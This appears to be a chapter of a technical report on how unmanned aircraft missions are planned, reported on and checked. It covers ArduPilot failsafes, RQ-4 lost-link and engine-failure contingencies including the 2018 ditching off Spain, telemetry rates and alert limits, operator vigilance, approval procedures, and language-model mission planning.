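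### A contingency route inside the mission

ArduPilot's ordinary failsafes for aeroplanes trigger one standard reaction, such as returning to the launch point. The settings in its *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* can instead make the aircraft jump to a chosen item in the mission file when a failure occurs. The planner can then write the reaction like any other part of the mission.

Suppose the normal flight ends with a landing at item 9. Item 10 could make the aircraft circle at its current position for 30 seconds, and the items after it could lead back to the airfield. The planner specifies the current position by entering zero for both latitude and longitude, which in an ordinary waypoint would mean a point in the Atlantic off West Africa. If the planner sets AFS_WP_GPS_LOSS to 10, the aircraft jumps to item 10 after three seconds without GPS. AFS_WP_COMMS does the same for a lost link,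 after 10 seconds by default.

The planner also has to decide what happens when the link comes back. By default, the aircraft returns to the mission item it was flying towards before the failure. If the link keeps failing, the aircraft could repeatedly abandon and resume its mission. ArduPilot can limit how many times the aircraft resumes, or keep it on the contingency route even after the link recovers.

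A link can also fail in only one direction. ArduPilot checks for a lost link by listening for regular "heartbeat" messages from the ground station. If the aircraft still receives them but its own messages do not get through, the operator sees a lost link, but the aircraft does not detect one and continues flying when the operator may expect it to turn for home. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a setting that also makes the aircraft react when its radio reports that the ground station is receiving nothing.

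ArduPilot's developers wrote the advanced settings for the Outback Challenge, a competition whose rules put the safety of the surrounding airspace above the survival of the aircraft. An aircraft with these settings can deliberately crash if it crosses the geofence, or if it loses GPS and its ground link at the same time. It will do so only if one setting has the value 42. With most other values, the aircraft only reports that it would have crashed, which lets people test the configuration safely.

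These systems react only to faults they can detect. ArduPilot warns that its ordinary failsafes will not detect a failed motor or an aircraft about to hit the ground, and will not prevent setup mistakes by the user.

### A hold longer than the fuel

Cantwell gives the example of an aircraft whose lost-link plan is to hold for three hours and then return to base. If it loses its link with two hours of fuel left, it circles until it runs out of fuel and crashes.

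A plan like this can become unsafe during the flight even if it was safe when written. The longest safe hold is the remaining flying time minus the time needed to get home and a reserve. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 12 hours, is five hours from base and needs a one-hour reserve. It can hold for six hours, so a stored three-hour hold is safe. After four hours of patrolling at the same distance from base, it has fuel for eight hours and can hold for only two. The stored hold is now an hour too long, even though the aircraft still has plenty of fuel for its current task.

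Pilots therefore have to keep the lost-link plan up to date during the flight. Air Combat Command's briefing guide for handovers between RQ-4 pilots includes the lost-link timer and the fuel needed for the lost-link route. Pilots must also know the route's altitudes and holding positions, because the aircraft could otherwise spend hours circling in icing conditions.

A hold that ended at a certain fuel level, instead of after a certain time, would avoid the problem in Cantwell's example. PX4's distance-aware return works on a similar principle. But Cantwell estimates that each additional set of automatic inputs on a large military aircraft costs millions of dollars to develop and certify. Relying on a person to update the plan is often cheaper, but it works only if that person remembers to do it before the link fails.

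### Fewer links near a border

Backup data links can make an RQ-4D less predictable near a border, because while the aircraft is switching between links, the pilot may not know whether it has received a command to turn.

Cantwell's solution is to shut off all the backup links. The aircraft then either receives commands immediately over the main link or follows its lost-link plan, which in this case is to turn away from the border at once. Suppose that changing links could take 60 seconds, whereas the lost-link plan starts after 10. At 350 knots, the aircraft could fly almost 11 kilometres while changing links, but less than 2 before starting its lost-link plan.

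This method makes the reaction more predictable but a lost link more likely, and even a short interruption can now end the surveillance run. Air Combat Command normally requires two command links for an RQ-4 flight, although a squadron commander can approve continuing with one where the airspace rules allow it.

A lost-link plan needs to suit the aircraft's route. When an aircraft patrols back and forth along a border, the border is on its left on one leg and on its right on the next, so a stored left turn would be dangerous on the first leg and safe on the second. A waypoint well inside friendly territory would work for both legs, provided that the aircraft takes the shorter turn towards it.

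Engineers could instead let the aircraft choose its own response. In 2010, Adolf and Andert described such a system for low-altitude flight in *Onboard Mission Management for a VTOL UAV Using Sequence and Supervisory Control*. Their test aircraft at the German Aerospace Center could switch to a higher level of autonomy when it lost its data link, and their design allowed it to find a collision-free path back to base. They argued that unpredictable events at low altitude, for example in cities, are likely to require decisions on board. But they deliberately left out learning during flight, and warned that interactions between simple automatic behaviours can be almost impossible to explain. Cantwell considers predictability the most important quality of an aircraft without a link.

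Air traffic controllers also need to predict where the aircraft will go. When an RQ-4 loses its link, the pilot must keep trying to restore the link and tell controllers the expected flight path by any means available. The aircraft's transponder, a radio that identifies it to radar, can also send 7400, the code for a lost link.

An MQ-4C Triton, a US Navy relative of the Global Hawk, sent the lost-link code over the Persian Gulf on 9 April 2026, according to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026). It descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes and reportedly switched to 7700, the general emergency code, before its signal disappeared. Five days later, The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) reported that the Navy had confirmed the loss but that the cause was still unknown. The codes alone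 do not show whether the aircraft descended because it was programmed to do so after losing its link or because something else failed.

### An airfield within 150 nautical miles

An engine failure limits the aircraft's range even when the link works. Without its engine, an RQ-4 has about 45 minutes of battery power for controlled flight, and Air Combat Command gives its glide range as 150 nautical miles (278 kilometres). Planners must therefore keep an approved emergency airfield within that distance along the whole main route, as far as is practical and the mission permits. The authority that ordered the mission accepts the risk of any gaps.

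Suppose a straight route connects two approved airfields 500 nautical miles apart, with no others nearby. The aircraft can glide back to the first airfield from anywhere in the first 150 miles, and on to the second from anywhere in the last 150. That leaves

500 − (2 × 150) = 200 nautical miles

from which it can reach neither. At 350 knots, it spends about 34 minutes in this gap. One more airfield halfway along the route would close it.

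The gap is wider if the airfields are off the route. An airfield d miles from the route covers √(150² − d²) miles of it in each direction. If both airfields are 90 miles from the route, each covers 120 miles towards the other, and the gap grows to 260 miles, or about 45 minutes of flight.

Wind changes the position of the gap. Gliding 150 miles in 45 minutes requires an average speed of 200 knots over the ground. A steady 50-knot headwind would reduce the distance to about 112 miles, while a tailwind of the same strength would increase it to about 187. On the straight route, if the wind blew from the first airfield towards the second, the gap would still be 200 miles long but would begin almost 40 miles earlier. A pilot who relied on the still-air calculation could turn back towards an airfield that was already out of reach.

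When planners review RQ-4 mission plans each year, they must compare the current engine-failure coverage with the best coverage possible. This lets them find any gap that a newly available airfield would close.

### Choosing where to crash

If an RQ-4 cannot reach an airfield, or could land there only with undue risk to people and property, the crew should use a stored crash location. Air Combat Command calls these locations termination points on land and ditch points at sea. Planners place termination points in unpopulated areas and ditch points away from shipping lanes, oil rigs and other activity at sea. They may load only points that the proper authority has approved.

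For an emergency in flight, the RQ-4 manual sets an order of preference:

1. Land at an approved primary or divert airfield.
2. Land at an emergency airfield, after the pilot in command has coordinated the landing.
3. Fly a ditch route or crash in an area approved beforehand.
4. As a last resort, let the aircraft crash on its present course.

The order allows an aircraft to be lost, even if it might have reached a runway, when trying to reach it would endanger people. A pilot gliding towards a distant airfield faces the same choice with less certainty, because the aircraft may come down short of it in a place nobody has checked. Planners must also keep routes to divert and emergency airfields away from populated areas as much as possible.

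### The loss off Spain in June 2018

On 26 June 2018, an RQ-4B from Grand Forks was flying to the Middle East to join US Central Command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 11 hours and 49 minutes into the flight, the aircraft began to show faults for low oil quantity and pressure. An oil line in the engine had cracked from repeated stress and was leaking quickly. The engine shut down 26 minutes after the faults began.

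The pilot turned towards Naval Station Rota in southern Spain, the only divert airfield with waypoints in the mission file. The aircraft glided on auxiliary power for almost an hour. The pilot then concluded it would not reach Rota and ditched it off the coast. The aircraft and its sensors, worth $98.83 million, were a total loss. Air Force Times' *Global Hawk drone crashed off the coast of Spain in June* (2018) places the crash in the Gulf of Cadiz, near Rota. Nobody was hurt. The Air Force did not announce the loss until reporters asked about it, and then cited "operational concerns".

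Three airfields in Portugal were closer than Rota. The accident board found that the pilot could have used any of them if planners had included their waypoints, stitched or unstitched. Planners had left them out because administrative problems kept them off the list of available airfields. Since Global Hawk pilots do not learn to land manually, the pilot could either try to reach Rota or ditch the aircraft in the sea.

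The missing airfields also mattered before the engine stopped. At 350 knots, an aircraft covers about 150 nautical miles in 26 minutes, which matches the glide range in the current manual. If the mission file had included a nearer airfield, the pilot might have used some of that time to approach it under power.

The gaps in coverage were already known. In 2015 the commander of the 9th Reconnaissance Wing had asked for "100 percent" C3 coverage, but the squadron did not follow this guidance on this flight. C3 more likely refers to C-3, the RQ-4's engine-failure contingency, because the issue was a lack of emergency airfields, although Air & Space Forces Magazine explains it as command, control and communication. Air Combat Command found that similar flights since 2015 had gone ahead with known gaps that people considered acceptable.

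Accepting a gap can be reasonable. Suppose an engine fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If every flight spent 34 minutes in a gap, an engine would fail there about once in 175,000 flights. For a $98.83 million aircraft, the average loss would be about $560 per flight, which may be worth paying for a shorter route or a mission that would otherwise be impossible. Off Portugal, however, planners could have reduced the gap by completing the paperwork for airfields that already existed.

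The board also found "overconfidence" among Global Hawk operators, particularly in the 69th Reconnaissance Group at Grand Forks. The aircraft had performed almost flawlessly over 295,000 flight hours. Pressure to meet commanders' demands had drawn the group's attention away from the risks of repeatedly flying such long missions.

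## Deciding what the aircraft reports and when

An aircraft can follow its mission file without sending anything to the ground, but then its operator cannot tell whether the flight is going well. People therefore choose reporting parameters before take-off. These set what the aircraft reports, how often, and which events trigger an alert.

Reports come in four kinds. Status reports arrive at regular intervals with the aircraft's position, height and fuel. Alerts arrive when a measurement crosses a limit. Decision requests let the operator approve or veto an action. The fourth kind goes to people outside the crew, such as air traffic controllers or a headquarters, and the pilot makes many of these reports by radio or telephone.

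| Kind of report | Who usually sets it | Too sparse | Too frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic status | Autopilot developers, through default rates that a ground station can change | The operator works from an old position | Messages fill the data link and arrive late |
| Alerts | Engineers, with some limits left to planners and operators | The operator learns of a fault too late | The operator stops trusting alerts |
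| Requests for a decision | Designers, when they choose how much the automation does alone | The operator loses a say, and may lose attention | The operator approves without thinking |
| Reports to others | Regulators and commanders | Other people plan around the wrong flight | Reporting distracts the crew |

### Setting message rates

MAVLink gives each type of message its own interval. To receive the aircraft's position once a second, a ground station sends command 511 with two values, as ArduPilot's *Requesting Data From The Autopilot* shows. The first is 33, the number of the position message, and the second is 1,000,000, the interval in microseconds. An interval of 100,000 produces ten reports a second. Entering 1,000 in the belief that the unit is milliseconds would request 1,000 reports a second.

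Under MAVLink's *Message Rates*, setting a message's interval to −1 turns the message off, and setting it to 0 restores the default rate. A new rate applies only to the link that carried the command to change it, so an aircraft can send detailed reports over a short-range radio and far fewer over a satellite link.

The operator may not have chosen any of these rates. Popular ground-station programs automatically request data four times a second, which is too much for some satellite links. In *ArduPilot MAVLink telemetry reliability and latency over an Iridium Certus satellite service*, Dade (2026) tested a real autopilot and satellite modem. At the usual rate, the autopilot produced 3,253 bytes a second, but the satellite service could carry only about 2,750 bytes (22 kilobits) a second from the aircraft.

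The link would therefore fall behind by about 500 bytes every second. If the equipment stored the excess instead of discarding it, after one minute a new position report would be delayed by 11 seconds, and after ten minutes by almost two minutes. The operator would still see the aircraft moving steadily across the map, but at a position it had already left.

Dade halved the requested rate, which cut the data to 1,689 bytes a second. In ten-minute ground tests at this rate, the direct link was down for no more than about 1% of the time, and never for longer than four seconds at a time. In most tests, a message and its reply took about one second on average. Dade also advises setting the autopilot to refuse rate changes from the ground station, because a program that connects later could otherwise request the faster rate again.

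Adding a virtual private network, which encrypts the connection, made the link much less reliable. In one test, no data arrived for 48 seconds, and then the delayed messages came in a burst. In the same test, no command could reach the autopilot for almost two minutes.

### What a slow satellite link leaves out

Some satellite services are too slow or expensive for even a reduced stream. MAVLink's *High Latency Protocol* replaces the stream with a single summary message, HIGH_LATENCY2. In ArduPilot's *MAVLink High Latency Mode*, the aircraft sends this summary every five seconds. The setup in PX4's *Iridium/RockBlock Satellite Communication System* sends one message a minute by default, and each takes 10 to 15 seconds to arrive.

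Cost is one reason for the long interval. The satellite provider charges one credit for every 50 bytes, and PX4 quotes prices of 4 to 11 pence a credit. The summary's fields add up to 42 bytes, and the older MAVLink 1 format adds 8 bytes of addressing and error checking, so a summary in that format costs exactly one credit. On a 12-hour flight, reporting once a minute costs £29 to £79. Reporting every 10 seconds would cost £173 to £475, if the modem could send reports that quickly.

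The summary includes the aircraft's position, heading, speed, battery level and current waypoint, but not its bank or pitch angle. It gives the heading in steps of two degrees. The speed fields can report at most 51 metres per second, which is enough for most small UAVs but less than a third of the RQ-4D's speed of 180.

Two fields partly make up for the long gaps between messages by giving the fastest climb or descent and the largest position error since the last message. A brief plunge therefore still appears in the next report even if the aircraft has levelled off. Faults appear only as yes-or-no flags, so the operator can learn that the engine has failed but not that its oil pressure has been falling for 20 minutes.

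Under the protocol, ground stations also should not use the slow link to send a new mission, move a geofence or change the autopilot's settings. The operator can still send single commands, but a new route has to wait for a faster link, so planners must load every contingency route before the aircraft flies out of radio range. Neither side sends heartbeats, which ArduPilot normally uses to detect a lost link.

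The ground station can start the satellite link while the radio still works. The operator can then check that summaries are arriving before the aircraft depends on them.

### How far the aircraft flies between reports

At 350 knots, an RQ-4D covers 1.8 kilometres between reports 10 seconds apart and 10.8 kilometres between reports a minute apart. The time a report takes to arrive adds to this distance:

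greatest age of the latest report = interval between reports + delivery time

If an aircraft reports once a minute and each report takes 15 seconds to arrive, the latest report can be 75 seconds old. An aircraft flying at 350 knots would then be 13.5 kilometres past its reported position. The survey quadcopter from the earlier sections, flying at 10 metres per second, would be 750 metres farther along its 1,400-metre route. Its operator would receive only two or three reports during the survey.

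An old position does little harm while the aircraft follows its route, because the operator can work out where it should be. It matters more when the aircraft does something unexpected or the operator has to act at a precise place. In the earlier border example, the pilot had to order a turn at least 17 kilometres from the border. If the reported position might be a minute old, the pilot would have to order the turn almost 30 kilometres from the border, including the effect of the tailwind.

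Different measurements need different reporting intervals. Air Combat Command allows RQ-4 flights with a restricted type of jet fuel if the crew checks a particular temperature every 15 minutes. The aircraft can travel about 160 kilometres between checks, but a temperature that changes slowly may not need more frequent ones. Extra requests can also carry risks. In 2021, a Global Hawk workstation lockup coincided with requests for status.

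### Choosing a limit for an alert

An alert can reach the operator without waiting for the next periodic report, but only if someone has chosen a suitable limit. MAVLink's guidance on navigation errors shows how such a limit works. The autopilot predicts what each sensor should measure next and compares the prediction with the actual measurement. It then calculates

ratio = difference ÷ (allowed number of standard deviations × standard deviation)

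where the standard deviation describes how much the difference normally varies. If it is 2 metres and the autopilot allows five standard deviations, the limit is 10 metres. A GPS position 6 metres from the prediction has a ratio of 0.6. At 12 metres the ratio is 1.2, and the autopilot rejects the measurement.

MAVLink recommends alerting users to any ratio above 1.0 and letting them choose whether to receive alerts for ratios between 0.5 and 1.0. A developer can easily get this wrong, because navigation software often works with the square of the ratio. Comparing the square with 0.5 would move the optional alert in this example from 5 metres to about 7.

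The ratio can also have no value if the autopilot is ignoring a sensor. Software normally treats a comparison with a missing number as false, so a rule that triggers an alert "above 1.0" would not send one. The operator could then wrongly assume that the sensor is healthy.

Each MAVLink status message has one of eight severity levels, from emergency down to debugging information. A low battery, for example, is a "warning", the fifth most serious level. MAVLink also lets a planner set a geofence so that the aircraft reports crossing it but takes no other action. The aircraft will then turn back only if an operator notices the alert and intervenes.

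### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an aircraft has one real fault every 100 flight hours. Its alert system detects 95% of faults and also produces one false alert every 10 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sensitive alert can be hard to trust. In 100 hours, the operator receives an average of 0.95 real alerts and 10 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10) = 8.7%

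or about 9%. Better detection would barely help, since even a system that caught every fault would only raise the share to 9.1%. To make half the alerts real, engineers would have to reduce false alerts to about one every 105 hours.

The table compares this invented system with two others. The first has a stricter limit, which reduces detection to 80% but produces a false alert only once every 50 hours. The second uses the original limit on a more reliable aircraft, which has a fault once every 1,000 hours.

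| Invented system | Faults in 1,000 hours | Faults detected | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| Stricter limit | 10 | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| More reliable aircraft | 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |

With the stricter limit, an alert is more than three times as likely to be real, but the system misses four times as many faults. That could be a good trade for camera faults but a terrible one for engine faults. On the more reliable aircraft, fewer than one alert in 100 is real, so an operator could work for months without seeing a real one and might understandably be slow to check the next alert.

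People can also catch a problem before it reaches any limit by watching how a reading changes. Air Combat Command's briefing guide for handovers between RQ-4 pilots covers trends in link status, faults and navigation quality as well as the current readings. Without the trends, a new pilot might see a poor but acceptable reading and not realise that it was good an hour earlier.

### Requests for a decision, and boredom between them

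Under management by consent, the operator receives a request for a decision before every action. Designers can reduce these interruptions by letting the automation take more actions without consent. The operator then has less to do and may find it harder to pay attention when a request does arrive.

This is already a problem on UAVs that need frequent attention. One Predator pilot described most of the job as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake" in an interview quoted in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues.

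The vigilance decrement is a decline in attention during a long watch. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for rare signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes this decline as one of the most robust findings in research on attention. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a broader review, reports that the decline does not appear in every study and may be easier to see in a group's average than in any one person.

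Researchers also disagree about why vigilance declines. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts two views. Peter Hancock blames the dull displays in typical experiments, which bore people and make them feel they have no control. If he is right, a better ground station display could solve much of the problem. Joel Warm and colleagues argue that automation makes the decline more likely however good the display is, because it turns an active controller into a monitor.

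Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants spent almost half the time distracted, and their ability to concentrate on the task declined. According to the abstract, their reaction times "decreased", which literally means that they became faster, although boredom more usually slows people down.

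Distraction did not always lead to poor results. The best participant paid attention for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1% lower by regularly switching attention back to the vehicles. Four of the five best participants were distracted for more than a third of the session.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tried to encourage this habit with sound. Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with doorbell-like chimes and one without. The chimes became more and then less frequent in a regular cycle, regardless of what the vehicles were doing. Participants could use laptops, read and talk to each other. Two researchers later classified their attention from video recordings.

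The task required about 2% of each student's time, or five minutes in four hours. The students spent seven times as long on it, often by giving the vehicles unnecessary instructions. They were distracted for 12% of the time, compared with 44% in an earlier study. The chimes made no statistically significant difference to scores or attention. Some students found them confusing, much like false alerts, because they were already watching the screen when the chimes called for their attention.

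The researchers saw some promise in how the least attentive student did with the chimes. This student followed their rhythm and scored above the group's average in that session, but scored higher in the session without chimes. One person's results are weak evidence either way, especially since the session with chimes came first and the student had more practice by the second. The group was also small, young and unusually resistant to boredom, and was competing for a $250 prize.

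The gap between 12% and 44% suggests that designers should not count on a fixed level of attention from operators. Fifteen seconds to veto a request may be enough for an operator who is watching the screen, but not for one who has turned to a laptop. These experiments do not identify an ideal number of requests per hour.

### Reports to people outside the crew

The RQ-4's pilot in command must make sure that people whose plans depend on the aircraft hear about large deviations from the planned mission, including any extension of more than 30 minutes or a landing more than 30 minutes early. The notice goes to the squadron's operations supervisor, the forward base, the air operations centres and the ground sites that handle the aircraft's imagery.

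The 30-minute limit keeps crews from reporting every small delay, but an RQ-4 can cover more than 300 kilometres in that time. Air Combat Command gives no equivalent distance for a change of route, so the pilot has to judge whether a detour counts as a large deviation.

Crews must also record link outages, fault codes and other important events in a flight log, which can become evidence in an investigation. If a fault affects safety or the mission, someone must phone the maintenance unit immediately after the crew changes over. The unit could therefore not hear about a fault early in a shift for hours, unless the crew asks for help sooner.

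If the link is lost and controllers cannot confirm the aircraft's position, the pilot must warn them and the forward bases about what the aircraft might do.

Some reports come too late to affect a flight but let others check how an organisation uses its aircraft. Units that fly RQ-4 missions within the United States, apart from training and similar flights, must submit an annual report by 1 October. The report describes the types of mission, the sensors, any information the unit collected or shared, and any help it gave to other government agencies.

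Small civilian UAVs often have to send identifying information to the public as well. In the United States, FAA rules require most of them to broadcast remote identification, a short-range radio message that people nearby can receive, often with a phone. At least once a second, the aircraft sends an identifying number, its position, altitude and speed, the time, and the location of its control station. A separate module fitted to an older aircraft sends the take-off location instead of the control station's location.

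A police officer or an angry neighbour can use the message to find the person flying the aircraft, but the public cannot look up the owner's name from the identifying number. Operators cannot broadcast less often to protect their privacy. If the broadcast fails during a flight, they must land as soon as practicable.

### Who decides what the operator can know

An operator can act on a fault only after learning of it, so whoever sets a reporting threshold decides what the operator can know in time to act. The quadcopter in the previous section needed 47% of its battery to fly home from 5 kilometres away. If an engineer sets the only battery alert at 20%, an operator who responds immediately can still lose the aircraft, because the alert comes too late for the flight home from that distance.

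The operator's share of the responsibility depends on what information they had besides the low-battery alert. If the screen showed the battery level throughout the flight, the operator could have turned back before the alert. If the aircraft sent only the alert, much more of the responsibility belongs to the person who set it to trigger at 20%, or to the planner who sent the aircraft 5 kilometres away without changing that setting.

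In the 2018 loss off Spain, the crew received the first fault reports 26 minutes before the engine stopped. If engineers had set the aircraft to report only a complete engine failure, the pilot would have had the same duties but no warning before the engine stopped.

Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses what the aircraft reports or when. An operator who leaves PX4's satellite reporting interval at one minute may never have considered what could happen between reports. Air Combat Command's changeover guide has no separate item for alert limits, so a pilot who takes over mid-flight may depend on limits that neither pilot chose or discussed.

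## Checking and approving the plan before flight

After planners choose the route, contingency routes and reporting parameters, other people can check the plan for mistakes before takeoff. For an RQ-4, these reviewers include unit leadership, the crew, the officials who approve airfields and sometimes a foreign government. They check for different things, but they can still all miss the same mistake.

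### Who approves an RQ-4 mission plan

After planners build an RQ-4 mission plan, unit leadership approves and lists it, and the crew confirms that it has an approved version. Air Combat Command asks approvers to consider how predictable the flight path is, to minimise loss of life first and damage to equipment and property second. Approvers could therefore prefer a long route around a town to a short one across it, even if the long route makes losing the aircraft more likely.

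Planners must tell Air Combat Command when they finish their annual review of the plans. Officials re-evaluate primary and divert airfields every two years and should re-evaluate emergency airfields every three. If a change at an airfield affects safety, they withdraw the airfield's approval until someone corrects the problem or planners update the mission plans.

Unit leadership cannot approve the airfields and crash points in the plan. Who can depends on where they are.

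| Location | Who approves an airfield | Who approves a crash point |
|---|---|---|
| United States, including Guam | Air Combat Command's director of operations | The same director; on land, only on military ranges and property |
| Canada | Canada | Air Combat Command's director of operations |
| Other countries | The host nation | The host nation, including in its territorial waters |

The entry for Canadian crash points seems inconsistent with the manual's general rule that host nations approve crash points abroad. International waters have no host nation to approve crash points, and crews may ditch the aircraft there if no emergency or divert airfield is available.

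For an airfield abroad, the senior American defence official in the country coordinates the request, and the regional air command validates the result. An election or a change of government policy can raise information security concerns that make a good runway unacceptable. An airfield within reach can therefore be unavailable, as were the Portuguese airfields missing from the mission file in 2018.

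Under a clause in the manual, the headquarters that orders a mission accepts the risk of any gap in emergency airfield cover. It is well placed to judge whether the mission is worth the possible loss of an aircraft. But the clause does not require anyone to describe the gap or sign for it, so a headquarters could accept the risk by ordering the flight without knowing the gap exists.

The pilot in command can still delay the mission. It then may not depart until the conditions that caused the delay have improved. No commander may give it to another pilot under the same conditions, which stops a headquarters from looking for a more willing pilot.

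### How long the crew has to study it

Air Combat Command requires dedicated planning time before sensitive reconnaissance flights, exercises and aircraft transfers. It also requires this time when any crew member is new to the operating area or, for most reconnaissance missions, has not flown there in the last 45 days. The whole crew plans together, normally on the day before the flight. Squadron commanders usually allow six hours, but can allow as few as four if the mission is simple or if staff and computers have already prepared much of the data.

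Under an alternative called "show and go", the crew plans on the day of the flight. Commanders must have the crew report at least two and a half hours earlier than usual, so a crew that normally arrives an hour and a half early arrives at least four hours early. Commanders cannot use this method if any crew member has never flown in the area. Local training flights normally get at least three hours of planning.

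Crews that only launch the aircraft, land it or fly it to and from the operating area need no dedicated planning, but they may not carry out the mission itself. If a delay would force an unprepared crew to take over in the operating area, the flight ends early. The responsible commander can waive dedicated planning for a reconnaissance mission of high enough priority, but only in writing and for one mission at a time. The commander can delegate this decision no lower than a two-star general. The clause on airfield gaps has no comparable safeguards.

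Even six hours is not enough to check everything. If a mission file has 200 waypoints, a crew that did nothing else would have 108 seconds for each, or 72 seconds with the four-hour minimum. The crew also has to study the weather, fuel, airspace, threats, communications, emergency airfields and contingency routes, so it has to trust that planners and unit leadership have checked most of the stored values. Unit leadership may also trust the planners, so a value can pass through all three groups when only one has looked at it.

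### What each kind of check can find

Software can do some of this work. A format check looks for missing fields, unknown commands and impossible values. Terrain and fuel checks compare the file with outside information, such as a height map or the expected wind, so they can be wrong if that information is inaccurate or out of date. For example, a height map from last year will not show a new crane.

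Operators can run the mission file in a simulation, where it controls a computer model of the aircraft. This can reveal problems that checking each line separately would miss, such as a turn that has to begin before the previous one has ended. But each run tests only one set of conditions. At ten minutes per run, the 600 combinations of waypoint and failure in the earlier example would take 100 hours on one computer, and testing them all in five different winds would take 500 hours.

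Formal verification uses mathematics to examine every possible sequence of steps in a model of the system. It either proves that they all meet a written requirement or produces one that does not. Engineers often write the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For the quadcopter survey from the earlier sections, a requirement might be

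G ¬(over farmhouse) ∧ F(at north-east corner ∧ F landed)

where G means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and F means "eventually". The quadcopter must never fly over the farmhouse, and must at some point reach the north-east corner and later land.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the proof applies to the model, not to the actual aircraft. If the model of an RQ-4D banks at 20 degrees in every turn but the real aircraft banks at 10, the real turn is about twice as wide. The aircraft could then cross a border that, according to the proof, it would never reach.

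Writing requirements down precisely can reveal conflicts between them, even without a proof. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where one driving handbook recommends a one-metre gap when passing a parked car and another forbids crossing a double white line. On a narrow road, a self-driving car may be unable to follow both. A UAV planner could find a similar conflict between a minimum distance from houses and a tight geofence.

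A second reader can notice that a plan makes no sense for its purpose, but a reader who checks the finished file line by line may follow the planner's reasoning and repeat the same mistake. It is probably better for the reader to work out a rough route from the original order before opening the file. In *GURU*, a paper about their own company's product, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an AI model's confidence in its own answer is a poor safety check because it shares the model's blind spots.

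The table shows which check could find various mistakes in the survey.

| Mistake | Check that could find it |
|---|---|
| A waypoint has no latitude | Format check |
| A waypoint is below ground | Terrain check |
| The battery is too small for the route | Battery check |
| The route home after a lost link hits a pylon | Simulation, if it includes the pylon and a lost link at that point |
| One rare sequence of failures leaves the quadcopter hovering until its battery is empty | Formal verification, if someone has required it to land |
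| The survey lines are too far apart for the camera | A second reader who knows the camera |
| The survey covers the neighbour's field | Someone who knows which field the customer meant |

Someone has to compare the plan with what people wanted, because other checks can pass a valid plan that nobody intended. Suppose the planner draws the survey one field too far east. The coordinates are valid, the ground is flat and the battery is large enough. In simulation, the quadcopter photographs the field perfectly. A formal proof confirms that it visits all four corners, because the planner copied the required corners from the same map. A second reader who works from that map will agree. Finding the mistake may mean phoning the customer. The 155-knot taxi command of 1999 was also valid but unintended.

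### Calling a play

Planners can avoid some mistakes by reusing parts of plans that people have already checked. In *Delegation Architectures*, Christopher Miller proposes that operators direct military UAVs the way a coach directs a sports team. The coach calls a named play, and the players, who already know it, work out the details.

Miller describes five ways to delegate a task to software, which an operator can combine.

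| The operator specifies | Example for the survey | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Photographs of the whole field | Achieve it by any available means |
| A plan | Fly the boundary anticlockwise | Follow it, whatever the outcome |
| Something to avoid | The farmhouse | Avoid it |
| Something to include | A pass over the north-east corner | Include it |
| Priorities | Sharp photographs matter more than a short flight | Find the best balance |

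If the software cannot carry out any of the first four, it must report this to the operator.

One prototype offered three plays for teams of combat UAVs, including "Airfield Denial", an attack to put an airfield out of use. This play already included a flight to the target, an attack and a flight out. The operator had to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" to have the software complete the plan, or go on to specify the formation, the altitude or individual waypoints. If the target was too far away for the aircraft's fuel, the software reported that it could not produce a workable plan.

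In the simplest case, an operator could plan a mission for several aircraft with only five selections. Approval is easier if people have already studied and tested the play, because they can concentrate on the few values that change. However, the operator may never have read the long plan that those selections represent. The operator and the software need to interpret the play the same way. For example, if a UAV is already in the air, the software has to leave the take-off out of "Airfield Denial".

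Miller's first condition for delegation is that the supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome and has matching authority. An operator who knows a play only by name is still responsible for the outcome but may not know enough to use that authority. Operators may also need a play that is not in the playbook, and the prototype gave them no way to create one.

### Orders in ordinary language

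Language models, the software behind chatbots, let an operator describe a mission in ordinary words. Researchers differ widely in how much of the planning they give these models.

In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the language model has only a small role. It picks out details such as the start, the destination and the places to visit. Conventional software then chooses a route, steers it around restricted airspace and adds take-off and landing patterns. The pilot accepts the written plan, the route and the path in turn before uploading the result. In tests, 97.4% of missions succeeded for 1,000 random pairs of airports in Indiana, and 97.7% for 1,000 pairs across the United States. Most failures entered restricted airspace. The software flags such plans and either searches again or passes them to the pilot.

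These rates measure how well the software plans a route, but not how accurately the model interprets an order. In a separate test on everyday dialogues, eight language models correctly extracted between 70% and 87% of details such as places, times and names. If a model extracts the wrong airport, the software can still plan a valid route to the wrong city. The model also leaves out information it has no field for, so the plan does not change if a pilot mentions that the cargo is urgent medicine.

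The system in *Chat with UAV* (2025) classifies a spoken or written order by type of task, then builds a list of commands from a predefined library. It also checks the length of the list, because the aircraft's hardware may not be able to handle a very long one. This check cannot detect a short list that sends the aircraft to the wrong place.

### Valid commands and failed missions

A language model can produce commands that an autopilot accepts and still fail the mission. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, Lim, Khor and Chong (2025) tested language models that people can run on their own computers. Three of the four model families produced valid flight commands every time, but the best pairing of a language model with an image-recognition model completed only 40% of its missions.

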